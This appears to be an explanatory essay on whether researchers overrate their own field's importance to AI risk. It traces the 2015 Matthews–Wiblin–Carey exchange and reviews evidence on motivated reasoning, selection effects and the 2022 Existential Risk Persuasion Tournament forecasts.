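# Motivated cognition among researchers who argue that their own field matters to AI risk

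## The dispute over computer scientists and AI risk

Motivated cognition is thinking in which the wish for a certain conclusion affects which evidence a person looks for, how strictly they test it and when they stop looking. Researchers may engage in it when asked how much their own field matters. The suspicion that they do has been part of the debate about AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction) since at least August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in the Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* that computer science majors "have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. He acknowledged that he might be overgeneralizing.

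### What Matthews saw

Matthews had just come back from Effective Altruism Global, a conference held from July 31 to August 2 on a Google campus in Mountain View, California. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Matthews admired the movement and had known it as one that mostly fought global poverty, but at the conference AI seemed to be taking over. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he called a panel on AI risk the "most hyped event" of the weekend. Its speakers were Elon Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that works on AI risk.

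These people worried, roughly, that a capable machine could do enormous damage in pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* gives the usual example of an AI that is assigned to make paperclips and converts the Earth into them. Several attendees told Matthews that, compared with this risk, global poverty was a "rounding error."

They meant it as arithmetic, which Matthews laid out in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone who lived up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 percent of it. Bostrom allowed for travel between the stars and for human minds running on computers, and estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. On that figure, lowering the chance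 of extinction by one part in 10^30 saves 10^22 lives in expectation, far more than any poverty programme could. Matthews reported that people commonly answered his doubts with this argument. He replied, in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) excerpts, that the same logic would oblige people to pay a wizard ten dollars for a spell against extinction.

With his remark about computer science majors, Matthews moved from criticizing the argument to criticizing the people making it. He described the movement as very white, very male and full of tech workers, and he thought its ideas had come to reflect the "class position and interests" of its members. He saw that the belief suited the people who held it, and inferred that the make-up of the group explained the belief.

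Motivated cognition might explain the crowd Matthews saw, but inferring it from the crowd alone skips a step. An insider works in the field being judged, and an outsider does not. Closeness means a researcher's ties to a field through training, job, funding, reputation or friendships. A conflict of interest is narrower, and exists when a person stands to gain or lose by the answer they give. A computer scientist on a panel deciding whether to double the budget for computer science has a conflict of interest. If a friend asks the same computer scientist over dinner whether AI is dangerous, the closeness remains, but the scientist may have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Motivated cognition differs from both because it is a fault in the reasoning itself, and a person can have every temptation to commit it and still reason well. Matthews had evidence of closeness, but he would have seen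 the same crowd if people who understood computers had simply noticed a real danger first, or if people who already cared about AI had gone into computing because of it.

In a 2022 article for Vox, Matthews wrote that he had been wrong in 2015 "for a silly reason": he had thought the whole idea of superintelligent AI ridiculous. That had made his inference feel safe, because a motive is the natural way to explain why clever people hold a belief that looks absurd. In 2026 he went further, writing in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." Both retractions concern how seriously to take AI, and they leave open whether the people at the conference had reasoned well about what to do.

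### Who the early worriers were

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, answered that December. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, gave three factual reasons for thinking that Matthews had misread the people involved. (He also argued that the charge would fail even if its facts were true.)

Wiblin's first reason was that the early adopters were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. He was studying genetics and economics when he became worried. As he remembered it, computer scientists were if anything slower to come round than people in neighbouring fields. He gave no count, although one would have been possible, starting with the names on early papers. The conference panel loosely fits his account, since only Russell came to it as a university AI researcher, but four speakers are a tiny sample. Wiblin's and Matthews's accounts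 can both be correct, because Wiblin described a small group some years earlier and Matthews described the tech workers who filled the hall in 2015.

The first reason has a further problem, which one of Wiblin's sympathetic commenters raised without treating it as a problem. The commenter wrote that Matthews should have said "math" or "math and philosophy" instead of "CS." That would have been more accurate, since MIRI's research at the time was largely mathematical and its best-known results concerned cooperation and decision theory. But the correction doesn't answer Matthews's charge, because if mathematicians and philosophers had persuaded each other that the world needed mathematics and philosophy, he would have been wrong only about which fields were involved.

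Wiblin's second reason was that the belief is discouraging. In the early days nobody could see a clear path to a solution, most of those who were worried (including Wiblin) thought themselves unqualified to look for one, and many became anxious and despondent. People do not usually talk themselves into beliefs that make them despair. This is a reasonable point about motive, but it again rests on Wiblin's memory of the people around him, and a person can be miserable about the end of the world and still enjoy being one of the few who saw it coming. The writer Cal Newport has since made almost exactly this accusation, claiming in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that recent progress in AI made long-standing worriers, in their own minds, "the potential saviors of humanity." Newport was also guessing at other people's motives, so his claim is no better supported than Wiblin's, but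 it does show that the emotional argument can be used on either side.

The material rewards for worrying about AI also grew after Wiblin wrote. Matthews reported in the article on REDEF that by the summer of 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given over $480 million since 2015 to causes it connected with the long-term future, including AI. A student who took up the worry in 2021 could expect grants and colleagues, which were mostly unavailable to someone who took it up in 2005. Wiblin's reply is a much better defence of the person who started in 2005.

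The third reason seems to me-too arguments of this kind the hardest to answer.

 

Almost everyone Wiblin knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to put their skills to good use on another cause, such as poverty or factory farming. Someone who already has a satisfying way to improve the world has little need to invent another. If this pattern held generally, it would remove much of the motive that Matthews supposed. But the sample consists of Wiblin's acquaintances in a movement that had started with poverty, so it provides little evidence about AI researchers who never belonged to that movement.

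In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey replied by describing how three people became concerned with AI risk. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had wanted to build AI but had to turn to making it safe. Bostrom began as a philosopher, came to AI because it seemed important as well as interesting, and avoided science fiction so that it would not bias him. Russell was already a professor of AI when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky had a point, despite Yudkowsky's writing style, which Carey called grating. Carey thought these stories looked more like people overcoming bias than succumbing to it.

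He gave no sources for these stories, though a biographer could check most of the facts. Three prominent people may not be representative of everyone at a conference, and their stories are not equally strong evidence. Yudkowsky gave up a plan he cared about, which is some evidence, but he stayed with the same subject and became more important in it. Russell is the only one of the three who matches Matthews's description. He is also the most useful case for Carey, because he already had a distinguished career in AI before he started worrying about its risks and did not need the cause.

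Carey also complained that people who work on AI risk "can't win," because critics dismiss them as uninformed if they are not computer scientists and accuse them of self-promotion if they are. That is a fair objection to anyone who makes both criticisms, but the passages Carey quoted from Matthews contain only the charge of self-promotion.

### The money and the remedy

A commenter on Wiblin's post relayed a different objection, that the money in computing was in companies. On this view, a programmer looking for a flattering belief would do better with "earning to give," the idea that one can do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary, because it offers both the income and the glory. The commenter added, with a smiley, that this opens up another line of criticism.

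Unlike most claims in the exchange, this one can be checked against pay data, although nobody in the thread did so. In one example from Matthews's 2022 article, Jeff Kaufman, then a software engineer at Google, and his wife Julia Wise earned $782,158 in 2021 and gave away $400,000. One household illustrates the alternative but proves nothing about average salaries. The objection also leaves out that people want things from work besides money. Matthews wrote that the harshest critics saw concern for the far future as an excuse to do interesting computer science, and a high salary elsewhere doesn't rebut that charge.

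Another commenter proposed a fairer version of the charge. Perhaps computer scientists were right or wrong about the danger for ordinary reasons, but it was suspicious that their preferred remedy was more computer science research and not, say, political lobbying. The commenter also listed some replies: a few people were doing other kinds of work, it often makes sense to stick to what one knows, and this particular problem may really need computer science. Carey's post supports the first, since he pointed to efforts to rally researchers, brief politicians and forecast the technology. The third is the one that matters, and it needs an argument about AI, which information about who was worried can't provide.

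### Three judgments in one sentence

Matthews's remark conflates three judgments. The first, that AI risk is large, is an importance claim, a claim that a risk or subject is serious and deserves attention. The second, that work in a particular field would reduce the risk, is a relevance claim. The third is that the field should get more people or money, which requires comparing the field with all other uses of those people and that money. Wiblin's three reasons mostly support the first judgment, while the commenter's fairer version disputes the second and third. This is a large part of why the two sides seem not to address each other's arguments.

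Suppose a computer scientist works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Before choosing a specialty, she read the arguments on both sides about AI risk and concluded that the risk was serious. She now believes that her methods could secure some of the software around an advanced AI system, and colleagues in other specialties, who gain nothing by it, agree. When a foundation asks her where its next ten million dollars should go, she says formal verification. Her answer is biased because she searched the rival proposals line by line for flaws but accepted the first rough estimate of what her own field could do. That bias does not undermine her beliefs that AI risk is serious and that verification would help.

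By 2022 Matthews accepted that AI safety was urgent and important, but he had "much less faith" that anyone had a workable strategy, and he was not giving money to it. He worried that an intervention might make things worse, and gave the example of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The foundation meant to help safety research, but the grant may also have sped up the technology.

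Carey's position was similar, as his replies in the comments show. He was confident that machines would gain dangerous abilities. When a commenter asked for evidence that anybody could change the outcome, he said that this was harder. He listed some theoretical results, millions in donations, a popular book and meetings with governments, but conceded that none of it yet showed how to get to a safe system.

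The enormous numbers from the conference make this weakness more serious. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a field needs only a minute chance of helping to outrank malaria nets, and a researcher would need little self-deception to believe that his own field has one. Carey answered that serious advocates do not rely on minute chances. He wrote that MIRI had disowned that style of argument years before, and he thought the odds of useful work were at least comparable to a campaign volunteer's odds of swinging a US presidential election, which Wiblin had put between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Carey's argument is better than the one Matthews heard, but it still depends on somebody's estimate of how much the research would help, and the people best placed to make that estimate are often the ones who would do the research.

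### Which way closeness pushes

Matthews had in mind people whose closeness to a field leads them to overrate its importance, but closeness can also lead people to underrate a field's dangers. One of Wiblin's commenters thought that publicizing concern about AI worked against the interests of many people in tech. Wiblin's recollection that computer scientists were relatively resistant would fit that explanation, but they may equally have known something the others did not.

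In AI the two pressures can act on the same person. A longtime machine learning researcher may like the idea that the field will transform the world but hate the idea that it might kill everyone. Which pressure is stronger could depend on the person's job, because fear of AI brings grants to safety researchers but regulation to companies selling the technology. Knowing only that someone is an insider is therefore not enough to decide which way to correct their opinion.

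Wiblin accepted that biases could also affect people who worry about AI risk. He mentioned the old tendency to believe that one lives at a decisive moment in history, a belief that has usually been wrong and is not specific to computer scientists. But he did not find it helpful to accuse opponents of possible biases without evidence of how large each one is. Neither he nor Matthews had such evidence in 2015.

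## How wanting a conclusion changes the way people reason

Psychologists had been trying for decades to measure how much people's wishes affect their judgments. In the 1970s, critics of that work pointed out that people who reach a flattering conclusion may simply find it plausible given what they already believe, an explanation that seemed to fit every experiment then available. The psychologist Ziva Kunda answered the critics in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review that proposed how a wish could influence people's reasoning without their noticing.

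### A search that starts from the answer

Kunda distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. She argued that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational, and accept it only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The bias is in what they bring to mind as they build that case. They use only part of what they know without noticing, and might have built an equally good case for the opposite answer if they had wanted to.

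The computer scientist who recommends formal verification, her own specialty, to a foundation may go wrong as early as the question she asks herself. It is easier to reach a conclusion in favor of verification by asking "Could verification make advanced AI safer?" than by asking "What would make advanced AI safer?" Kunda thought that wanting a conclusion might do little more than lead people to ask the first kind of question, which could be enough to bias them because people testing any idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In one experiment she describes, people asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted things about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted.

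Next she searches her memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more examples of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled them faster. The computer scientist may likewise think first of the programs her colleagues proved correct, and only later, if at all, of the projects that ran out of money halfway. If she then turns to the literature, she will probably start with the authors and search terms that the successes suggested.

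A researcher applies a stricter test to evidence against her field. In 1987 Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. In a later study with a similar design, people threatened by the findings listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. They could still tell the strong parts of the method from the weak parts, but they rated them all lower.

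The last step is to stop looking once the preferred answer seems defensible. Psychologists disagreed about how much of the bias comes from stopping. Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues thought that people with different wishes follow much the same line of thought but stop at different points. Kunda thought that a wish could also change which facts and rules a person considers, and could lengthen the thinking as well as shorten it. Someone facing bad news may consider one possible flaw after another until they find a good one.

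Kunda also wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." Extraverts who had just learned that introversion was good for them rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but did not call themselves introverts. In another experiment, people heard some skills praised and others played down in a training session, and they adjusted their ratings of their own skills to match. The largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

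Wanting a conclusion sways people more when the question is vague. Kunda reports that people are more likely to consider themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear ones, and that the tendency shrinks when they have to use a specific definition. "Important for AI safety" is at least as vague as "sensitive." A mathematician can take it to mean fundamental, an engineer can take it to mean ready to use, and both can sincerely rank their own field near the top. Either would find it much harder to believe that a failed proof had succeeded.

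Kunda acknowledged that most of the evidence for a biased memory search was indirect, and she called the case "by no means ironclad."

### Stopping early

Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, describes an experiment in which the stopping can be observed. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and the others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

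The people who were hoping for green watched the strip for longer before they accepted the result. Everyone was looking at the same blank paper, so the strip can't explain the difference. Their hopes could explain it, but so could their expectations. Most people who feel well have good reason to think they don't have a dangerous deficiency, so if green means healthy, a strip that stays white is surprising and deserves a second look.

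Whatever the cause, stopping early can badly distort a conclusion even when the rest of the reasoning is sound. Suppose that arguments for and against a field's importance are equally strong and arrive in random order, and that each is equally likely to be for or against. A patient reader always reads five. An eager reader also reads up to five, but stops as soon as the arguments for outnumber those against. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five arguments, the patient reader finishes having read more arguments for than against in 16, and the eager reader does so in 22.

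| Arguments in the order they arrive | Eager reader stops after | Sequences (of 32) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1 | 16 | In favour |
| Against, for, for | 3 | 4 | In favour |
| Against, against, for, for, for | 5 | 1 | In favour |
| Against, for, against, for, for | 5 | 1 | In favour |
| Any other order | 5 | 10 | Against |

The eager reader ends in favour in 22 of the 32 sequences, or about 69 percent, and the patient reader in 16, or half. The difference comes from six sequences. In one of them, "for, against, against, against, for," the eager reader stops after the first argument and never reads the three arguments against, which would have changed the verdict.

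The eager reader counted each argument once, at its proper weight, and a colleague who checked the reader's notes would find no mistake in them. But the notes would cover only 2.75 arguments on average. If a hundred researchers read this way, each meeting the arguments in a different order, about 69 of them would endorse the field on evenly balanced evidence, and an outsider would see a solid majority in favor.

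An outsider would learn more by asking each researcher how far ahead the arguments were than by asking for a verdict. Every favourable verdict rests on a lead of one argument, while the ten unfavourable verdicts rest on leads of one, three or five. Across all 32 sequences, the leads on each side add up to 22. The eager reader's evidence is therefore not slanted on average, and a reader who said "slightly in favour, after one argument" would not mislead anyone. The harm comes from stopping at a lead of one and reporting it as a plain yes. Real arguments differ in strength and real researchers read many of the same papers, so the 69 percent figure illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the size of its effect in any field.

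### Sides assigned by chance

Kunda's heavy caffeine consumers chose their habit and the computer scientists in Matthews's audience chose their profession, so it is hard to separate the effect of having a side from the reasons for choosing it. The same problem arises with lawyers. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their own side, but points out that the lawyers chose which side to work for. People who find plaintiffs convincing may become plaintiffs' lawyers. To isolate the effect of having a side, someone else has to assign it, preferably at random.

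Linda Babcock and three colleagues ran a bargaining experiment for *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), and Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two people played a motorcyclist and the car driver he was suing for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded on those facts and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000. They then had thirty minutes to settle, with legal fees increasing every five minutes. If they failed, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560.

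Assigning roles at random rules out selection because people's earlier opinions don't affect which side they take. People who sympathize more with injured motorcyclists are as likely to play the driver as the motorcyclist. Over many pairs, a gap between the two sides' guesses must therefore come from something that happened after the roles were assigned.

Babcock and her colleagues also varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, and others after they had read it and made their guesses. Everyone had a side and the same money at stake by the time they bargained, so greed or toughness in bargaining would have affected both groups. Only the people who knew their role from the start could read the testimony as a motorcyclist or a driver would. Autor explains that the design rests on the prediction that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than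 to change an unbiased estimate already made.

Pairs who knew their roles before reading about the case settled less often. Autor adds that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how differently the two sides saw the case, as one would expect if the bias arose during the reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original.

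A follow-up with the same case gives an idea of how far apart two readers can end up. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, assigned roles at random to 98 business students, whose grades in a negotiation class depended partly on the outcome. In the 26 pairs that bargained without any special help, the motorcyclist's guess about the judge exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783. That is about 70 percent of the actual award, between two people who had read the same pages and had a reason to guess accurately. Thirty-five percent of these pairs failed to settle. (The other pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case first, and did much better.)

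### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors, unlike business students in a mock lawsuit, have professional standards to keep them honest. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors, all employed by one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers.

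Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those working for the investor. Each auditor judged five cases, so the difference comes to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. The effect is modest, but the incentive was also weak, since the company was hypothetical and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

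The auditors also gave their own view of the correct figures, but the evidence that their role affected this view is weaker. Auditors working for the company gave figures more favorable to it, but Moore and colleagues do not count the difference as statistically significant. They report a test statistic of 4.07, which implies a p-value of about .046, but give the p-value as .081. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the role had no effect.) The averages and spreads they report imply a value of about .07, so the difference probably falls just short of significance. The auditors' role clearly affected what they would approve, but it is uncertain whether it also affected what they thought was true.

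Moore and colleagues pursued that distinction in a second experiment, with 112 members of the public. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent advising each of them. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate. The panel's estimate was $14 million. The sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. If the agents had only been flattering their clients, they should have stopped when they were paid for accuracy and their clients couldn't see their estimates.

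The agents most relevant to researchers are those who received a fixed fee. They were close to their client but earned nothing from the client's success, and their only financial incentive was to be accurate. Their estimates still favoured their client's side. Agents whose pay depended on the sale price, or on the client's goodwill, were not significantly more biased, but with fewer than twenty agents in each pay group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. It is better evidence that bias can arise without a financial motive than that financial motives don't matter.

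Part of the gap may come from what the agents had read rather than from loyalty. Before giving their own figures, they saw their clients' valuations, which averaged $21.4 million for sellers and $12.3 million for buyers. An agent could have treated the client's number as information, or been influenced just by having it in mind. Moore and colleagues found that the agents' private estimates followed their clients' numbers. When they accounted for this, the side an agent worked for still made a difference. Researchers are in a similar position, because they hear their colleagues' estimates of the field's importance far more often than anyone else's.

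The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, where every agent received a fixed fee, 57 percent bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 percent were.

### Wanting or merely expecting

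The objection from the 1970s persists. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted it. This looks like motivated cognition, but Kunda conceded that the unwelcome study may simply have seemed less plausible to people with those beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine evidence.

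Such behaviour can be perfectly reasonable, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose two researchers agree that half the studies of a safety method are sound and always give the right answer, while the other half are flawed and give either answer at random. One researcher thinks the method is 80 percent likely to work, and the other thinks it is 20 percent likely. A new study reports that it works.

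For the first researcher, the chance of a sound study with this result was 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, and the chance of a flawed one was 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The probability that the study is sound is then 0.40/0.65, about 62 percent. For the second researcher, the same calculation gives 0.10/0.35, about 29 percent. They disagree about the study's quality, each in line with an existing opinion, even though neither wants a particular conclusion to be true.

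Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that this problem affects much of the research on political partisans, because Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want. Their argument applies directly to differences between how insiders and outsiders judge a field. When a verification researcher criticizes a paper attacking verification, an observer can't tell from her criticism alone whether she is protecting her career or has seen the method work many times.

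The random-role experiments largely avoid this objection, since a coin toss cannot give motorcyclists and drivers different beliefs beforehand. Kunda's caffeine experiment is an intermediate case. She used the men as a check, assuming that they held the same beliefs about caffeine as the women, which is reasonable but less secure than a coin toss. Even random roles don't prove that a wish caused the result, because a person with a role may notice different things in a file without caring who wins. Kunda allowed that wanting and expecting might lead people astray through the same one-sided search, and suggested that studying the search could be more fruitful than arguing over its cause. Her suggestion is useful to anyone trying to improve a judgment, though it doesn't help establish that a colleague acted in bad faith.

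Researchers also disagree about whether skill makes motivated reasoning worse. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues asked people to interpret a table of invented results. When the table concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually did better. When similar figures concerned gun control, those same people were more divided along political lines than everyone else, as if they had used their skill mainly when they disliked the obvious answer. This would be alarming for a report on the judgment of mathematicians and computer scientists, but the result has not held up well. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, meaning that they fixed their methods and analysis before collecting the data, and did not find the effect. Their failure to find it is a good reason not to claim that clever people are especially biased, but it does not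 show that cleverness protects them from bias.

### From students to researchers

None of the three main experiments tested scientists judging their own fields, but some evidence comes closer. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says studies have found that expert scientists, at least sometimes, judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found both lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident when they represent a client. The auditors had five years' experience on average, and neither age nor experience affected their results.

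Researchers differ from these people in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The motorcyclists and drivers had held their roles for less than an hour, with no friends on their side and no reputation to lose, while a researcher may have spent twenty years in a field. Many researchers also alternate between roles, much as Moore's agents did, arguing for their field in grant applications and advising funders on priorities at other times. If half an hour of pretending can shift a private estimate, a career could plausibly shift it further, but experimenters cannot test this by assigning careers at random.

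Science, however, has norms against motivated reasoning. MacCoun (1998) recalls those described by the sociologist Robert Merton, including disinterestedness, meaning that researchers should set aside their personal biases, and organized skepticism, meaning that the whole community has a duty to criticize. Unlike researchers, the agents in the experiments had no hostile reviewers. But reviewers in a specialty mostly check whether a proof or an experiment is correct, and they usually share the author's interest in the specialty being important. An inflated sentence about AI risk in a paper's introduction may therefore pass with little challenge.

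Experience often doesn't cure the bias, and Babcock and colleagues explain why. To learn of it, a lawyer would have to lose repeatedly in court, do worse than expected each time, and blame their own judgment rather than the judges. Lawyers at least get verdicts, while a researcher who says that formal verification will reduce the risk from advanced AI may wait decades to find out whether that was right. If no disaster happens, verification may not be the reason.

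## Selection, attention and knowledge as other reasons insiders rate their field higher

Babcock's experiment assigned participants to the role of motorcyclist or driver by coin toss, but researchers choose their own fields, then spend years thinking about them and learning things that outsiders don't know. Choice, attention and knowledge can each produce an insider-outsider gap (a difference between the average ratings that insiders and outsiders give the same field or risk), even if nobody cares what the answer is. The gap alone is therefore poor evidence of motivated cognition.

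### Who enters a field

Suppose a thousand students rate the importance of a field whose true importance is 5. Each has read a little and heard a few talks, so the ratings are noisy, but they are as likely to be too low as too high. They average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds fall between 4 and 6. Only students who rate the field above 6.5 go into it.

On a bell curve, about 6.7 percent of ratings lie above that cutoff, so 67 students enter. Their average exceeds everyone's by 1.94 standard deviations, which is the height of the curve at the cutoff (0.130) divided by the share of students beyond it (0.067). The insiders therefore average about 6.9 and the 933 outsiders about 4.9. This gap is a selection effect, meaning that it arises because the people who entered the field were those who already rated it highly.

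The insiders would also seem to agree with one another. Their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.39, against 1 for all the students, because students with a lower opinion of the field went elsewhere. An outsider could easily mistake this agreement for a consensus that experts had reached by studying the question.

Selection has a larger effect when fewer people choose the field. If only one student in a thousand enters, always the one with the highest opinion of it, the cutoff rises to about 8.1 and insiders average about 8.4. This complicates Wiblin's defence of the people who worried about AI in 2005. They had little to gain financially, but very few people made that choice, so selection could have been strongest among them.

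Real students also choose a field because they like the work or the supervisor. If liking the work counts as much as importance and is unrelated to it, and 6.7 percent still enter, the insiders' average falls to about 6.4. It should fall further over time, because the insiders in the example overrate their field due to early errors, which they ought to correct as they learn more. If they still average 6.9 after ten years, they have stopped revising their opinions, the ones who revised them have left, or the field is more important than the outsiders think.

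### Attention

In 1998 the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman published a survey of nearly 2,000 students at universities in the Midwest and Southern California. Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected someone like themselves to be happier in California. When they compared the regions, they thought about the weather, which differs a great deal, and forgot how little of life depends on it. The psychologists called this a focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight.

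A researcher who studies AI risk all day can describe a dozen ways an AI system might escape control, but perhaps only two ways a pandemic might start. When someone asks her which dangers matter most, the danger from AI is easier for her to imagine, whether or not she wants it to be the greater one.

The focusing illusion mostly affects claims about importance, but a similar problem affects claims about relevance. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named it the law of the instrument, by which a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. Kaplan thought it unsurprising that scientists tend to formulate problems in ways that require the techniques they are good at. Abraham Maslow made the hammer-and-nail version famous two years later. A verification researcher who hears "unsafe AI" and thinks of a program that violates its specification may simply have no other example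 in mind.

If researchers rate their own field higher because they pay more attention to it, a list of other dangers described in equal detail should narrow the gap. The list should have less effect on researchers who want their field to rank first, because they can find fault with every other item.

Seeing the odds of rare events can greatly change the risk estimates of people with no stake in the field. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger said his group had asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 percent. After the same people saw the true odds of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, their median answer fell to one in 30 million.

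They had learned nothing about AI between the two answers, yet the second was 600,000 times lower. The drop does not make the second answer better. When Karger's group removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps to mean "very unlikely." Still, an insider-outsider gap in small probabilities could partly reflect what each group had in mind when it answered.

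### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test of whether insiders' knowledge explains the gap is a tournament that Karger helped run between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute counts its 169 participants as 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts but usually no special training in the subject. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, and 9 in climate, while 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

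Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words.

The organizers could not easily pay people for accuracy, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

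Rose Hadshar reported the final AI forecasts in a post written with the institute. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organizers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12 percent for experts and 2.13 percent for superforecasters.

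AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when AI would become advanced than about the chance of very fast economic growth. According to Karger, the median expert expected AI to reach an advanced level, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

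The gap was widest on what societies would do with the technology, where an AI researcher has no obvious advantage over a well-read generalist. If technical knowledge produced the gap, one would expect it to be widest on technical questions. The groups still disagreed when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent.

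A defender of the experts could answer that people need to know how the systems work to see why they might be hard to control. That is possible, and four months of discussion should have given the experts time to explain it.

### Why nobody moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median forecast fell from 6 percent to 3, which halved the gap in percentage points. But the superforecasters' median moved away from the experts', from 0.5 percent to 0.38, so the experts' figure went from twelve times theirs to about eight times. Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion even for this narrowing, since the news could have changed people's minds over the same months.

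A gap due only to information should close when the informed side shares what it knows. Some of the discussion worked that way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He recalled a teammate who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey also recalled that the organizers had spread everyone's effort over 59 questions, which left little time for the main disagreements. In other exchanges, neither side gave the other any information. Karger remembered experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion.

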